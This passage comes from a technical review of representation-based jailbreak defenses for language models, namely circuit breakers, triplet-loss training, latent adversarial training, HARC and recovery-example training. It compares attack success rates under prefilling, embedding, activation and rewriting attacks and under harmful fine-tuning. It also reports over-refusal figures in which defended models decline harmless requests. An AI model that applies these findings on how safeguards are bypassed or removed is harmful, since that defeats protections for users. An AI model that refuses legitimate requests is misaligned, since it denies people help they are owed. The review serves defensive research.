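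The loss penalizes a state for keeping its original direction but doesn't specify a new one. A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, which leaves 4,095 dimensions at right angles to the original. Most of that space probably carries little meaningful information for the later layers, which would explain why the model's text becomes incoherent. Zou and colleagues suggest that future versions could instead steer the state toward the refusal direction or the token that ends a reply.

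Training combines the two losses with weights that change over its $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150, which gives these weights:

| Point in training | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start ($t = 0$) | 10 | 0 |
| Halfway ($t = 75$) | 7.5 | 2.5 |
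| End ($t = 150$) | 5 | 5 |

In the example, leaving the harmful state at (4, 3) would add 9.6 to the loss at the start of training and 4.8 at the end. A harmless state that drifted from (3, 4) to (4, 3), a distance of about 1.41, would add nothing at the start and about 7.1 at the end. Training can therefore disrupt harmful states first, even if this somewhat damages harmless ones, and repair that damage later.

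The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA matrices in every layer up to the 20th. Training took 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU. They also tried pushing harmful states toward random vectors. On Llama 3, two such versions failed to converge and a third left attack success at 9.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the cosine loss. On Mistral, a random target from RMU, an unlearning method, gave lower attack success than the cosine loss (2.8 compared with 7.0 percent) but a less capable model. The researchers seem to have preferred the cosine loss mainly because it trains reliably and does little damage to the model's capabilities.

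Zou and colleagues supplied the first words of a harmful reply and compared the models' hidden states with and without the circuit breaker. The states diverged sharply from layer 10 onward, before the model had written anything. When they disguised the spelling of a key word, Mistral's states diverged only after it had begun to write. In such cases the model starts a harmful answer and then drifts into meaningless text. The later state vectors also grew much longer, although the rerouting loss ignores length. A provider could use this change to detect the disruption and replace the meaningless text with a refusal.

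### Attack results from 2024

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, including one with no attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

| | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, rerouted | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
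| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Attacker optimizes the input vectors | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Attacker steers the hidden states | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

The three attacks that require more than an ordinary chat window raise Llama 3's original average considerably. Without them, the average would be 17.8 percent before rerouting and 2.4 percent after, so the relative improvement doesn't depend on including them. PAIR, which needs only ordinary text, remained the most successful attack on the rerouted Mistral.

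An adversarially trained version of Mistral did slightly better than rerouting against GCG, the automated prompt search it was trained to resist, with an attack success rate of 7.8 percent compared with 11.2 percent. But its average across attacks was 31.7 percent, and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. This supports the argument that acting on harmful outputs generalizes better than training against one attack.

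The method also worked outside plain text. In a version of Mistral that accepts images, rerouting reduced compliance under an image-based attack from 91.0 to 14.3 percent. When the researchers forced Llama 3 to begin with a tool call, it complied with 82 percent of harmful requests to use software tools before rerouting and 14 percent after. Cygnet, a Llama 3 variant that combines circuit breakers with other methods, averaged 0.8 percent compliance on the ten text conditions, but that result doesn't isolate what the circuit breakers contributed.

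None of these conditions changed the model's weights, so the table doesn't show how well the defense withstands fine-tuning. Steering the hidden states is the closest to fine-tuning, because an attacker could permanently add a fixed shift to the model. But fine-tuning is much more flexible, since it can adjust millions of weights and continue until the model gives the answers the attacker wants.

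Rerouting may not survive harmful fine-tuning. Unlike the harm representations in the probing studies, a circuit breaker directly obstructs that training. A model whose states have broken down gives coherent harmful answers a very low probability, so the training loss is high and pushes the weights toward restoring those answers. The defense is a LoRA update, so an equal and opposite update would remove it exactly. An attacker who has only the defended weights doesn't know the original update and would have to find something close to its inverse by training. The defense takes only twenty minutes to install, which suggests that the change needed to remove it isn't large, although removal may not be as quick. Independent tests of defended models, discussed later, measure how long circuit breakers last.

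### Detecting harmful states without disrupting them

Zou and colleagues also tested whether a monitor would do as well as changing the model. They trained probes on the same two datasets and ran them on every token of a reply. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the reply and gave a refusal instead. They set the threshold so that the probes would refuse about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

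Across five conditions, average attack success on Llama 3 fell from 32.6 percent to 9.0 with a linear probe, 6.8 with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1 with rerouting. On Mistral it fell from 80.6 percent to 19.0, 14.3 and 11.2, respectively. The neural-network probe achieved 87 percent of rerouting's improvement on Llama 3 and 96 percent on Mistral. Most of the benefit seems to come from detecting harmful states throughout the reply rather than disrupting them. However, the probes had an easier test because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't optimize against them.

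*SoK* (2026), a later survey of attacks and defenses, favors monitoring more clearly. The most effective defense it tested was a guard that reads hidden states, which kept attack success near zero for nine of eleven attacks. Circuit breakers added almost no overhead at inference but slightly reduced accuracy. These results make a monitor attractive for a company that hosts its own model, perhaps alongside rerouting. Circuit breakers have an advantage for open-weight models because they come with the weights and take some effort to remove.

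### Over-refusal and outside attacks

On 500 harmless WildChat requests, rerouting raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2 to 6.2 percent and Mistral's from 2.0 to 3.4 percent. Zou and colleagues considered these increases modest because Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from the same period, refused 20.6 percent of the requests.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside check published days after the code and models were released, found a much larger increase in mistaken refusals. The refusal rate rose from 4 percent to 38.5 percent on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. When a user mentioned a neighbor who deals drugs and likes explosives, the original Llama 3 expressed sympathy, but the rerouted version declined to help with illegal activities.

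Both measurements are probably right. In the LessWrong discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the people behind the check said they had repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests and got numbers similar to the original ones. Most WildChat requests are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful, while OR-Bench concentrates on requests near it. A rate of 38.5 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would be refused, but a fair warning for people whose work involves crime, medicine or security. XSTest can't settle the matter because its questions were part of the retain set.

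The same commenter suspected that the rerouted model had started reacting more to alarming words. For example, it refused to help a Covid patient who asked for treatment "without breaking the law." Another participant pointed out that the model also refused harmful requests that contained no such words, including French translations, so keyword matching can't be the whole explanation. The refusal in the neighbor example was fluent, which suggests that the model's ordinary refusal mechanism had become more sensitive. The refusals in Llama 3's retain set may have contributed, and running OR-Bench on a version trained without them would help show whether they did.

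Refusing suspicious-looking prompts may be acceptable for some products, but some of the improvement in robustness may have come from refusing more borderline requests. The extra refusals also weaken the comparison with probes. Zou and colleagues matched the two defenses on WildChat, where borderline requests are rare, so the rerouted model could have been much stricter than the probes on those requests.

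The outside check also found the rerouted model moderately vulnerable to an attack that aimed for a different opening to the reply, and highly vulnerable to one guided by the model's internal activations. One commenter objected that the first finding rested on a single example and that the useful measure is how much extra work the defense creates for an attacker. That measure seems right for comparing defenses, but even one success counts against a claim of robustness to unseen attacks. Another commenter linked to a report that someone had broken Cygnet within three hours. Zou and colleagues claim robustness only for single-turn conversations, and later work has found circuit breakers weaker in long ones.

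Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, retested the published Llama 3 circuit breaker with a variant of the attack on input vectors. They tried six configurations on each of 41 harmful requests and counted only the most harmful result for each request. The attack succeeded on 90.2 percent of the requests according to HarmBench's classifier, compared with 9.6 percent in the original study. Much of this difference comes from counting the most harmful of six results, since a single configuration succeeded on an average of 38.7 percent of requests.

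The classifier also overestimates the danger. Simko and colleagues found that it tends to classify a reply by its opening, even when the rest is incoherent, as a circuit-broken model's replies often are. When they counted only replies with a StrongREJECT score above 0.5, the attack succeeded on 29.3 percent of requests, compared with 90.2 percent for the original model. The circuit breaker therefore still prevented most of the useful harmful answers, though far fewer than the 2024 table suggests.

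### Contrastive representation learning

The rerouting loss compares each harmful state only with its own earlier version. It doesn't push harmful states away from harmless ones or bring different harmful states together. Simko and colleagues address both gaps with contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart.

Their loss uses triplets: a state, something it should be near and something it should be far from. Let $h_h$ and $h_b$ be the original states for a harmful and a harmless text, $h'_h$ and $h'_b$ the new states, and $\bar h'$ the average of the new harmful states in the current batch. With a distance $d$ and required margins $m_h$ and $m_b$, the two losses are

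$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\!\left(0,\ d(h'_h, \bar h') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max\!\left(0,\ d(h'_b, h_b) - d(h'_b, \bar h') + m_b\right)$$

The first loss pulls harmful states toward a common cluster and away from their original positions. The second keeps harmless states near their original positions and away from that cluster. A third term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to their original values.

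In the earlier example, moving a harmful state from (3, 4) to (4, −3) reduced circuit breaking's rerouting loss to zero, but the harmful loss here can still be positive. Suppose the harmful average is (1, 1), the margin is 3 and $d$ is straight-line distance. The new state is 5 away from the average and about 7.07 from its original position, so the harmful loss is 5 − 7.07 + 3 = 0.93 and training continues. At (1, −1) the distances are 2 and about 5.39, and the loss is zero. Clustering harmful states around their average should reduce the information they carry about each specific request, which would make it harder for the model to write a detailed answer to any of them.

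Simko and colleagues show that circuit breaking and RepBend, the method introduced in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), are both simplified special cases of their triplet loss. RepBend keeps states close to safe representations and pushes them away from unsafe ones, measuring both by straight-line distance. It also makes harmful states more alike. Straight-line distance has no upper limit, unlike the angle between two vectors, so training can keep lowering the loss by pushing states farther away. Simko and colleagues report that RepBend therefore needs careful stopping rules. The margin in their triplet loss removes this incentive once a state is far enough away.

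Simko and colleagues also changed how they collected harmful states. In a model with safety training, a plain harmful request mostly produces refusal-like states. Zou and colleagues handled this problem by removing requests. Simko and colleagues instead inserted a small attack module at a random layer and trained it to make the model produce harmful answers. They then trained the defense on the states that the module produced, and periodically retrained the module as the model changed.

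The next table compares the defenses on Llama 3 8B under the six-configuration attack. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and all figures are percentages.

| Defense | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Attack success, StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Triplet loss | 65.9 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
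| Triplet loss with attack module | 75.6 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

The difference between 12.2 and 4.9 percent is five successes versus two out of 41 requests, so the benefit of the attack module is uncertain. The order of the two triplet versions is reversed under the HarmBench classifier. The triplet defense's advantage over circuit breakers is clearer, and it also appeared in attacks that search over ordinary text. By HarmBench's classifier, a strengthened version of GCG succeeded on 13.8 percent of requests against circuit breakers and on none against the plain triplet defense.

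The triplet defense was weaker on Mistral than on Llama 3, though still better than circuit breakers. The version with the attack module can take up to 12 hours to train on one H200 GPU. Like the 2024 experiments, these did not test attacks that modify the model's weights. The researchers don't report results on OR-Bench, so it is unclear whether a wider gap between harmful and harmless states reduces over-refusal or makes the model misclassify more borderline requests.

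### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also intervene on hidden states but return to grading the model's outputs. During training, an adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the hidden states of a harmful request, and the model has to refuse anyway. If $c$ is a refusal, $r$ is a harmful reply and $P_\delta$ is the reply's probability under the disturbance, the adversary and the model minimize opposing losses:

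$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r) - \log\left(1 - P_\delta(c)\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log P_\delta(c) - \log\left(1 - P_\delta(r)\right)$$

If a disturbance gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.2, the attack loss is about 0.73 and the defense loss about 2.53. The next update therefore pushes the model strongly toward refusing under that disturbance. A limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps the adversary from overwriting the request. A further loss on harmless conversations preserves ordinary behavior, as in circuit breaking.

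This is targeted latent adversarial training, because the adversary tries to elicit a particular harmful reply. In earlier, untargeted versions, the adversary only tried to make the desired reply less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, only at the request's tokens.

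On Llama 3 8B, attacks that supplied the start of a harmful reply succeeded 48.8 percent of the time against the original model, 13.5 percent after additional refusal training, and 6.8 percent after the full method, which also included adversarial training on the input vectors. PAIR's success rates were 8.9, 14.3 and 3.3 percent, so the refusal training may have made that attack slightly more effective. The full method lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The model still complied with 99.8 percent of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones, but that result isn't directly comparable with OR-Bench.

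When latent adversarial training succeeds, the model refuses normally, whereas a circuit-broken model starts a harmful answer and becomes incoherent. A normal refusal is better for users, but the defense then depends again on the model's disposition to refuse. Fine-tuning also shifts hidden states, so training a model to refuse while its hidden states are perturbed might protect it against small shifts, which is roughly the idea behind Vaccine. But an attacker's fine-tuning has no fixed size limit and can change the later layers that turn the perturbed states into a refusal. When Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training to techniques for removing specific knowledge from a model, the model needed more examples to relearn that knowledge. This is encouraging, although relearning facts may be quite different from relearning to comply.

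*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) applies representation training to models whose safety is already weak. Its method first prunes strongly active abilities, such as reasoning, to expose the remaining safety features. It then trains the model's hidden states to move closer to those features. Circuit breakers use a prepared dataset to evoke harmful representations and push states away from them. This method instead takes its target from the model itself, so it can work only if the earlier training left usable safety features, which the probing studies make plausible but not certain.

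## Training harm recognition and refusal to activate together

Unlike circuit breakers, HARC (Chua et al., July 2026) tries to make the model refuse whenever it recognizes harm. It strengthens the harmfulness and refusal signals together, which should make either one harder to suppress with clever wording. HARC is a useful test of whether anchoring helps because no other method ties refusal to recognition so directly.

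### Harm recognition during generation

Most work on harm recognition examines a model's internal states around the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Chua and colleagues also examined the states during the reply. They collected harmless answers, refusals and harmful answers (which they obtained by removing the refusal direction while the model wrote). From the average states, they computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for replies, for a total of four directions including the two for requests.

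Some attacks hide the harm in a request from the model, but not the harm in its reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, requests rewritten by PAIR scored lower on harmfulness than ordinary harmless requests in nearly every layer. Requests rewritten by CodeAttack, which presents them as programming tasks, scored near zero. Yet when the model answered the PAIR requests, its internal states looked much like those for openly harmful text. Answering the CodeAttack requests also raised the harmfulness score, but only moderately. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5 7B.

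This reading may not amount to recognition. In Qwen, the harmfulness direction for replies has a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.31 with the one for requests, depending on the layer. A direction that separates harmful replies from harmless ones may partly encode subject matter, since a text about explosives differs from one about Roman history in many ways besides harm.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, tested for recognition by appending "Note that this is" to a model's partial reply and measuring how likely the model was to continue with "illegal and unethical". In an unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, the scores for harmful and harmless replies overlapped considerably when the researchers checked only the finished text, but much less when they took the strongest signal from any point during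 the reply. A model could still learn from its training data that such disclaimers tend to follow certain topics, but this is better evidence of recognition than a direction alone.

Their defense, SafeProbing, runs this check at a random 20 percent of the steps in a reply, using a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model. It stops the reply if the average loss on the disclaimer falls below 2.0, a typical probability of about 14 percent per token. Across seven attacks, the average defense success rate rose from 31.0 to 95.1 percent on Qwen and from 12.3 to 98.2 percent on Mistral 7B. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks hidden states through the reply and needs no training. Across 12 types of attack, it detected 95 percent on average and added 5.2 milliseconds per token.

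Both systems depend on someone running a monitor alongside the model. HARC changes the weights instead.

### The training losses

HARC's central loss is a hinge loss, which penalizes a value for falling short of a margin and ignores it once it gets there. Let $h_{\text{inst}}$ be the hidden state at the last instruction token and $h_{\text{post}}$ the state at the last template token before the reply. For a harmful request, the loss has the form

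$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{request}} = \max\!\left(0,\ m - \cos(h_{\text{inst}}, v_{\text{harm}})\right) + \max\!\left(0,\ m - \cos(h_{\text{post}}, v_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

For example, suppose the margin $m$ is 0.4 and a request's projections are 0.35 on the harmfulness direction and 0.05 on the refusal direction. The model nearly recognizes the harm but shows little sign of refusing. The loss is (0.4 − 0.35) + (0.4 − 0.05) = 0.40, of which the refusal term contributes 0.35. Chua and colleagues used a margin of 0.5.

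A matching loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}}$, compares the average hidden state of the reply with the two reply directions. Training combines these with two further terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{request}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The KL term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests close to their original values. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The refusal term is ordinary refusal training.

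The hinge losses apply to only a few layers, chosen using a score based on the angles among the four directions. The score identifies layers where harmfulness and refusal are well separated, excluding those near the start and end of the network. Training starts with the two best layers and increases the number to four over the first 1,000 steps. In Qwen, the chosen layers were 21 to 24.

Training moves the hidden states, so the original directions go out of date. Every 200 steps, the researchers re-estimated all four and blended 30 percent of each new direction with 70 percent of the old one. After 4,000 steps, or about 20 updates, the original direction's share is roughly $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08 percent (ignoring some rescaling). This keeps the directions current, but the final harmfulness direction is whatever separates harmful from harmless requests in the trained model, which may not closely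 match the signal the model had learned before.

### Whether HARC links the two signals

The loss is the sum of separate harmfulness and refusal terms. In the example, projections of 0.35 and 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20, or 0.40 and 0 all give a loss of 0.40. The loss doesn't require the harm signal to cause the refusal signal. Training could strengthen the harm signal and separately teach the model to refuse in response to another cue, such as alarming words.

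Chua and colleagues' main evidence for a link is that the harmfulness and refusal readings both rise after training on PAIR requests and on DAN requests, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character. But one would expect this whether or not the two are linked. A more direct test would be to suppress the harmfulness direction in a trained model and see whether its refusals disappear.

It is also unclear how much the harmfulness direction influences Llama 3.1 8B, one of HARC's two main models. Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to models' hidden states and counted how often their judgments flipped. In Qwen2.5 14B, 33 percent flipped. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23 percent flipped at first, but the harm direction flipped none in a stricter test that matched the strength of the intervention and included a random direction for comparison. The earlier steering results on Llama 3 8B suggest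 that the direction does have an effect, so the question is open. If it has little effect in Llama, raising it there may change the model's hidden states without changing its behavior much.

CodeAttack requests stayed close to harmless ones even after HARC training. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss producing almost no gradient for states nearly perpendicular to both directions. That doesn't follow from a hinge on cosine similarity. For a state $h$ at an angle $\theta$ to the target direction, the gradient of the cosine has length $\sin\theta / \lVert h \rVert$, which is largest when the two are perpendicular. A more likely reason is that the training set contained no CodeAttack requests, and a request disguised as code has little in common with the plainly harmful ones it did contain. If so, adding CodeAttack requests to the training data might help, which is close to what the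 researchers recommend.

Chua and colleagues also trained versions without some of the losses. The table gives each version's attack score, averaged over three attacks, and the share of harmless XSTest questions it refused, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Losses used | Llama attack score | Llama over-refusal | Qwen attack score | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.492 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.091 |
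| Refusal text | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| These plus request hinge | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| These plus reply hinge | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| All four | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Refusal text and the KL term, which limits over-refusal, account for about 70 percent of HARC's total improvement on Llama and about half on Qwen. Much of HARC's protection therefore comes from conventional refusal training, though the hinge losses also contribute. Using both hinges instead of one didn't make either model more robust on average, but it did reduce mistaken refusals. Every trained version included refusal text, so the table can't show whether the hinge losses would produce refusals by themselves.

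### Attack results and over-refusal

The main comparison covers four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, PAP (persuasive rewording) and DeepInception (nested fiction). GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to a range of 0 to 1. The result, which they call an attack success rate, is an average of graded harm, like a StrongREJECT score.

HARC's six baselines are the original model, fine-tuning on refusals, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, circuit breakers, RepBend, and CAST, which steers the model toward refusal while it runs. The capability score is an average over five tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

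| | Llama attack score | Llama over-refusal | Llama capability | Qwen attack score | Qwen over-refusal | Qwen capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.645 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
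| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.057 | 0.711 |

HARC cut the average attack score about 4.7-fold on both models, while over-refusal on XSTest fell and capability held steady. Few defenses achieve all three. Adding DPO nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama but doubled the attack score on Qwen, so the combination isn't reliably better than HARC alone.

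HARC's lead over the other representation methods is less certain. On Llama, circuit breakers came fairly close on attacks and nearly matched HARC on capability, but they did badly on Qwen even after the researchers tried several settings. HARC also trained on 40 times as many examples as circuit breakers did on Llama (4,000 steps of 24 examples, compared with 150 steps of 16). The RepBend figures come from the researchers' own reimplementation, which refused every harmless XSTest question and so may not show the method at its best. Refusal fine-tuning is the fairest comparison because it used the same data and training budget as HARC, and HARC clearly outperformed it.

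CodeAttack remained the hardest attack for HARC to defend against, with scores of 0.290 on Llama and 0.340 on Qwen. On Llama 3.1 70B, HARC reduced the scores for the other three attacks to below 0.01, but CodeAttack's score fell only from 0.688 to 0.242. The average score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 on that model and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5 72B.

Over-refusal rose on both of these larger models. On CoCoNot, another test that includes harmless requests, refusals went from 2.0 to 7.4 percent on Llama and from 2.7 to 14.8 percent on Qwen. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal at this scale as close to the original, which seems generous for Qwen. On both small and large models, no attacker knew about HARC and targeted its directions.

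### HARC under harmful fine-tuning

HARC's threat model excludes attackers who change the weights, but Chua and colleagues tested one such attack. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests paired with harmful answers and measured attack success every 20 steps. HARC's protection disappeared after roughly 160 examples, about as quickly as the protection from ordinary refusal fine-tuning. Circuit breakers gave partial protection up to about 400 examples. RepBend let nothing through, but only because it was already refusing nearly everything.

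The researchers attribute HARC's fragility to its changing only a small region of the model's internal states, which spares other abilities but leaves an attacker little to undo. That may contribute, but refusal fine-tuning doesn't target any such region and failed about as fast. Both defenses work by making the model refuse, which training on compliant answers directly counteracts. Circuit breakers damage the harmful text itself, so an attacker has to restore the model's ability to write it.

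The refusal direction may also be too unstable to tie harm recognition to. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on just ten harmful examples steadily weakened the activity of harmful requests along the model's refusal directions and shifted the directions themselves. If the same happens in a HARC-trained model, the harm signal could remain strong while the refusal signal fades.

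Chua and colleagues measured only attack success, so their test can't confirm this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some indirect support, since its probe of hidden states still worked as a defense after fine-tuning removed a model's refusals. Measuring HARC's harmfulness direction before and after the attack would show whether recognition survived there too.

This result is discouraging for durability because the most direct attempt to anchor refusal to harm recognition lasted no longer than ordinary refusal training. However, it comes from a single experiment on one 8-billion-parameter model. The attack may also have been unusually well matched to the defense, since its harmful answers came from the same process that had supplied text for HARC's reply directions. No outside group appears to have published a fine-tuning test of HARC, although the trained weights are public and the attack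 needs only a few hundred examples.

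## Extending safety training beyond the first tokens of a reply

Under harmful fine-tuning, HARC's protection wore off about as fast as that of ordinary refusal training. One explanation for this kind of fragility doesn't involve harm representations. Safety training may change little more than the first few words of a reply, which leaves later training little to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this problem shallow safety alignment. They proposed deep safety alignment, in which a model can return to a refusal even after it has begun a harmful answer. ICLR (2025), a major machine-learning conference, named the paper one of its three outstanding papers.

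### Where aligned and base models differ

Qi and colleagues compared two safety-trained chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with their base models. The chat models refused in very uniform ways. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time.

Starting a reply with a few words of refusal can prevent most harmful answers, even in base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A base model's training text contains many apologies that lead to refusals, so the model can already complete a refusal once it is started. Safety training could therefore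 succeed on ordinary tests just by making the apology likely.

To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers had both versions of each model read the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. The comparison uses the KL divergence. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, the divergence at position $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

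where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In an invented case with only two possible tokens, suppose the aligned model opens with "I" 99 percent of the time and with "Sure" 1 percent, while the base model's figures are 10 and 90 percent. The divergence is about 2.22. If twenty tokens later the aligned model splits 30 to 70 between two continuations and the base model splits 25 to 75, the divergence is only about 0.006.

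In both real pairs of models, the aligned model diverged from the base model far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later in it. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts nearly the same continuation as the base model. In the extreme case, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero and the rest of the answer, given that token, a probability of one. The full answer would have zero probability, but the model would still write all the rest if anything supplied the first token.

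The training data helps explain this. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model practices on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so the reward can't correct its behavior there.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the same effect mathematically, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A base model tends to continue a text the way it began, so the later tokens of a training example produce little gradient. If a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.9, the loss is about 6.9 on the first token and 0.1 on each later one, and nearly all the learning happens at the start. The first update leaves predictions at late positions close to the base model's, so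 the next update is small there too.

### The opening tokens under attack and fine-tuning

If alignment is shallow, a model should become unsafe when an attacker supplies the start of a harmful reply. Llama 2 Chat gave harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time after five supplied tokens and 57.0 percent after forty, with the first five tokens accounting for most of the increase in harmful answers.

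It also predicts that harmful fine-tuning will work fast, mainly by changing the opening of the reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked each token position separately. The first few positions had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

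Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar effect by accident. Llama 2 Chat often opens helpful replies with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the responses in datasets of summaries or database queries begin with the answer itself. This mismatch causes large updates at the opening tokens, which the researchers suspect disrupt refusals. Ten updates on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised attack success to 22.1 percent, close to the 25.5 percent reached after more than 600.

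### Recovery examples

The more direct remedy is to train the model on replies that start badly and then turn into a refusal. Each of these safety recovery examples combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $a$ and a refusal $r$. The training text keeps the first $k$ tokens of the answer and then switches abruptly: "[opening words of a harmful answer] I cannot fulfill your request." Only the refusal counts toward the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. With an ordinary request $x'$ and the model's own original reply $y'$ to preserve its general behavior, the loss is

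$$\mathcal{L} = -0.2\,\log p(r \mid x, a_{\le k}) \;-\; 0.8\,\log p(y' \mid x')$$

averaged over the examples. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

Qi and colleagues applied this method to Llama 2 Chat with only 256 harmful requests. As intended, the model's divergence from the base model rose substantially at later tokens. When attackers supplied the first forty tokens of the reply, their success rate fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. On the same requests, the success rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent for GCG, an automated prompt search, and from 54.9 to 11.3 percent for repeated sampling under different settings. General helpfulness barely changed. The comparison was with the original chat model, which had received no additional refusal training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra refusals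 rather than from where in the reply they start.

The results after further fine-tuning are more mixed. The next table gives attack success in percent on plain harmful requests. "Warm-up" means the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. Identity shifting trains the model to see itself as completely obedient. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to comply only when a request contains a secret phrase, and the table shows the rate with that phrase present.

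| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained | Recovery-trained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 55.2 | 51.5 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 53.9 | 37.0 |
| Backdoor poisoning | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

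Recovery training appears to work very well when models are fine-tuned on harmless data, but a simple warm-up does nearly as well. This also supports the idea that large early updates cause the accidental damage. Recovery training helps when the fine-tuning data contains plain harmful examples, though more than half of the harmful requests still succeed. It makes no real difference against backdoor poisoning when the models with and without it both have a warm-up.

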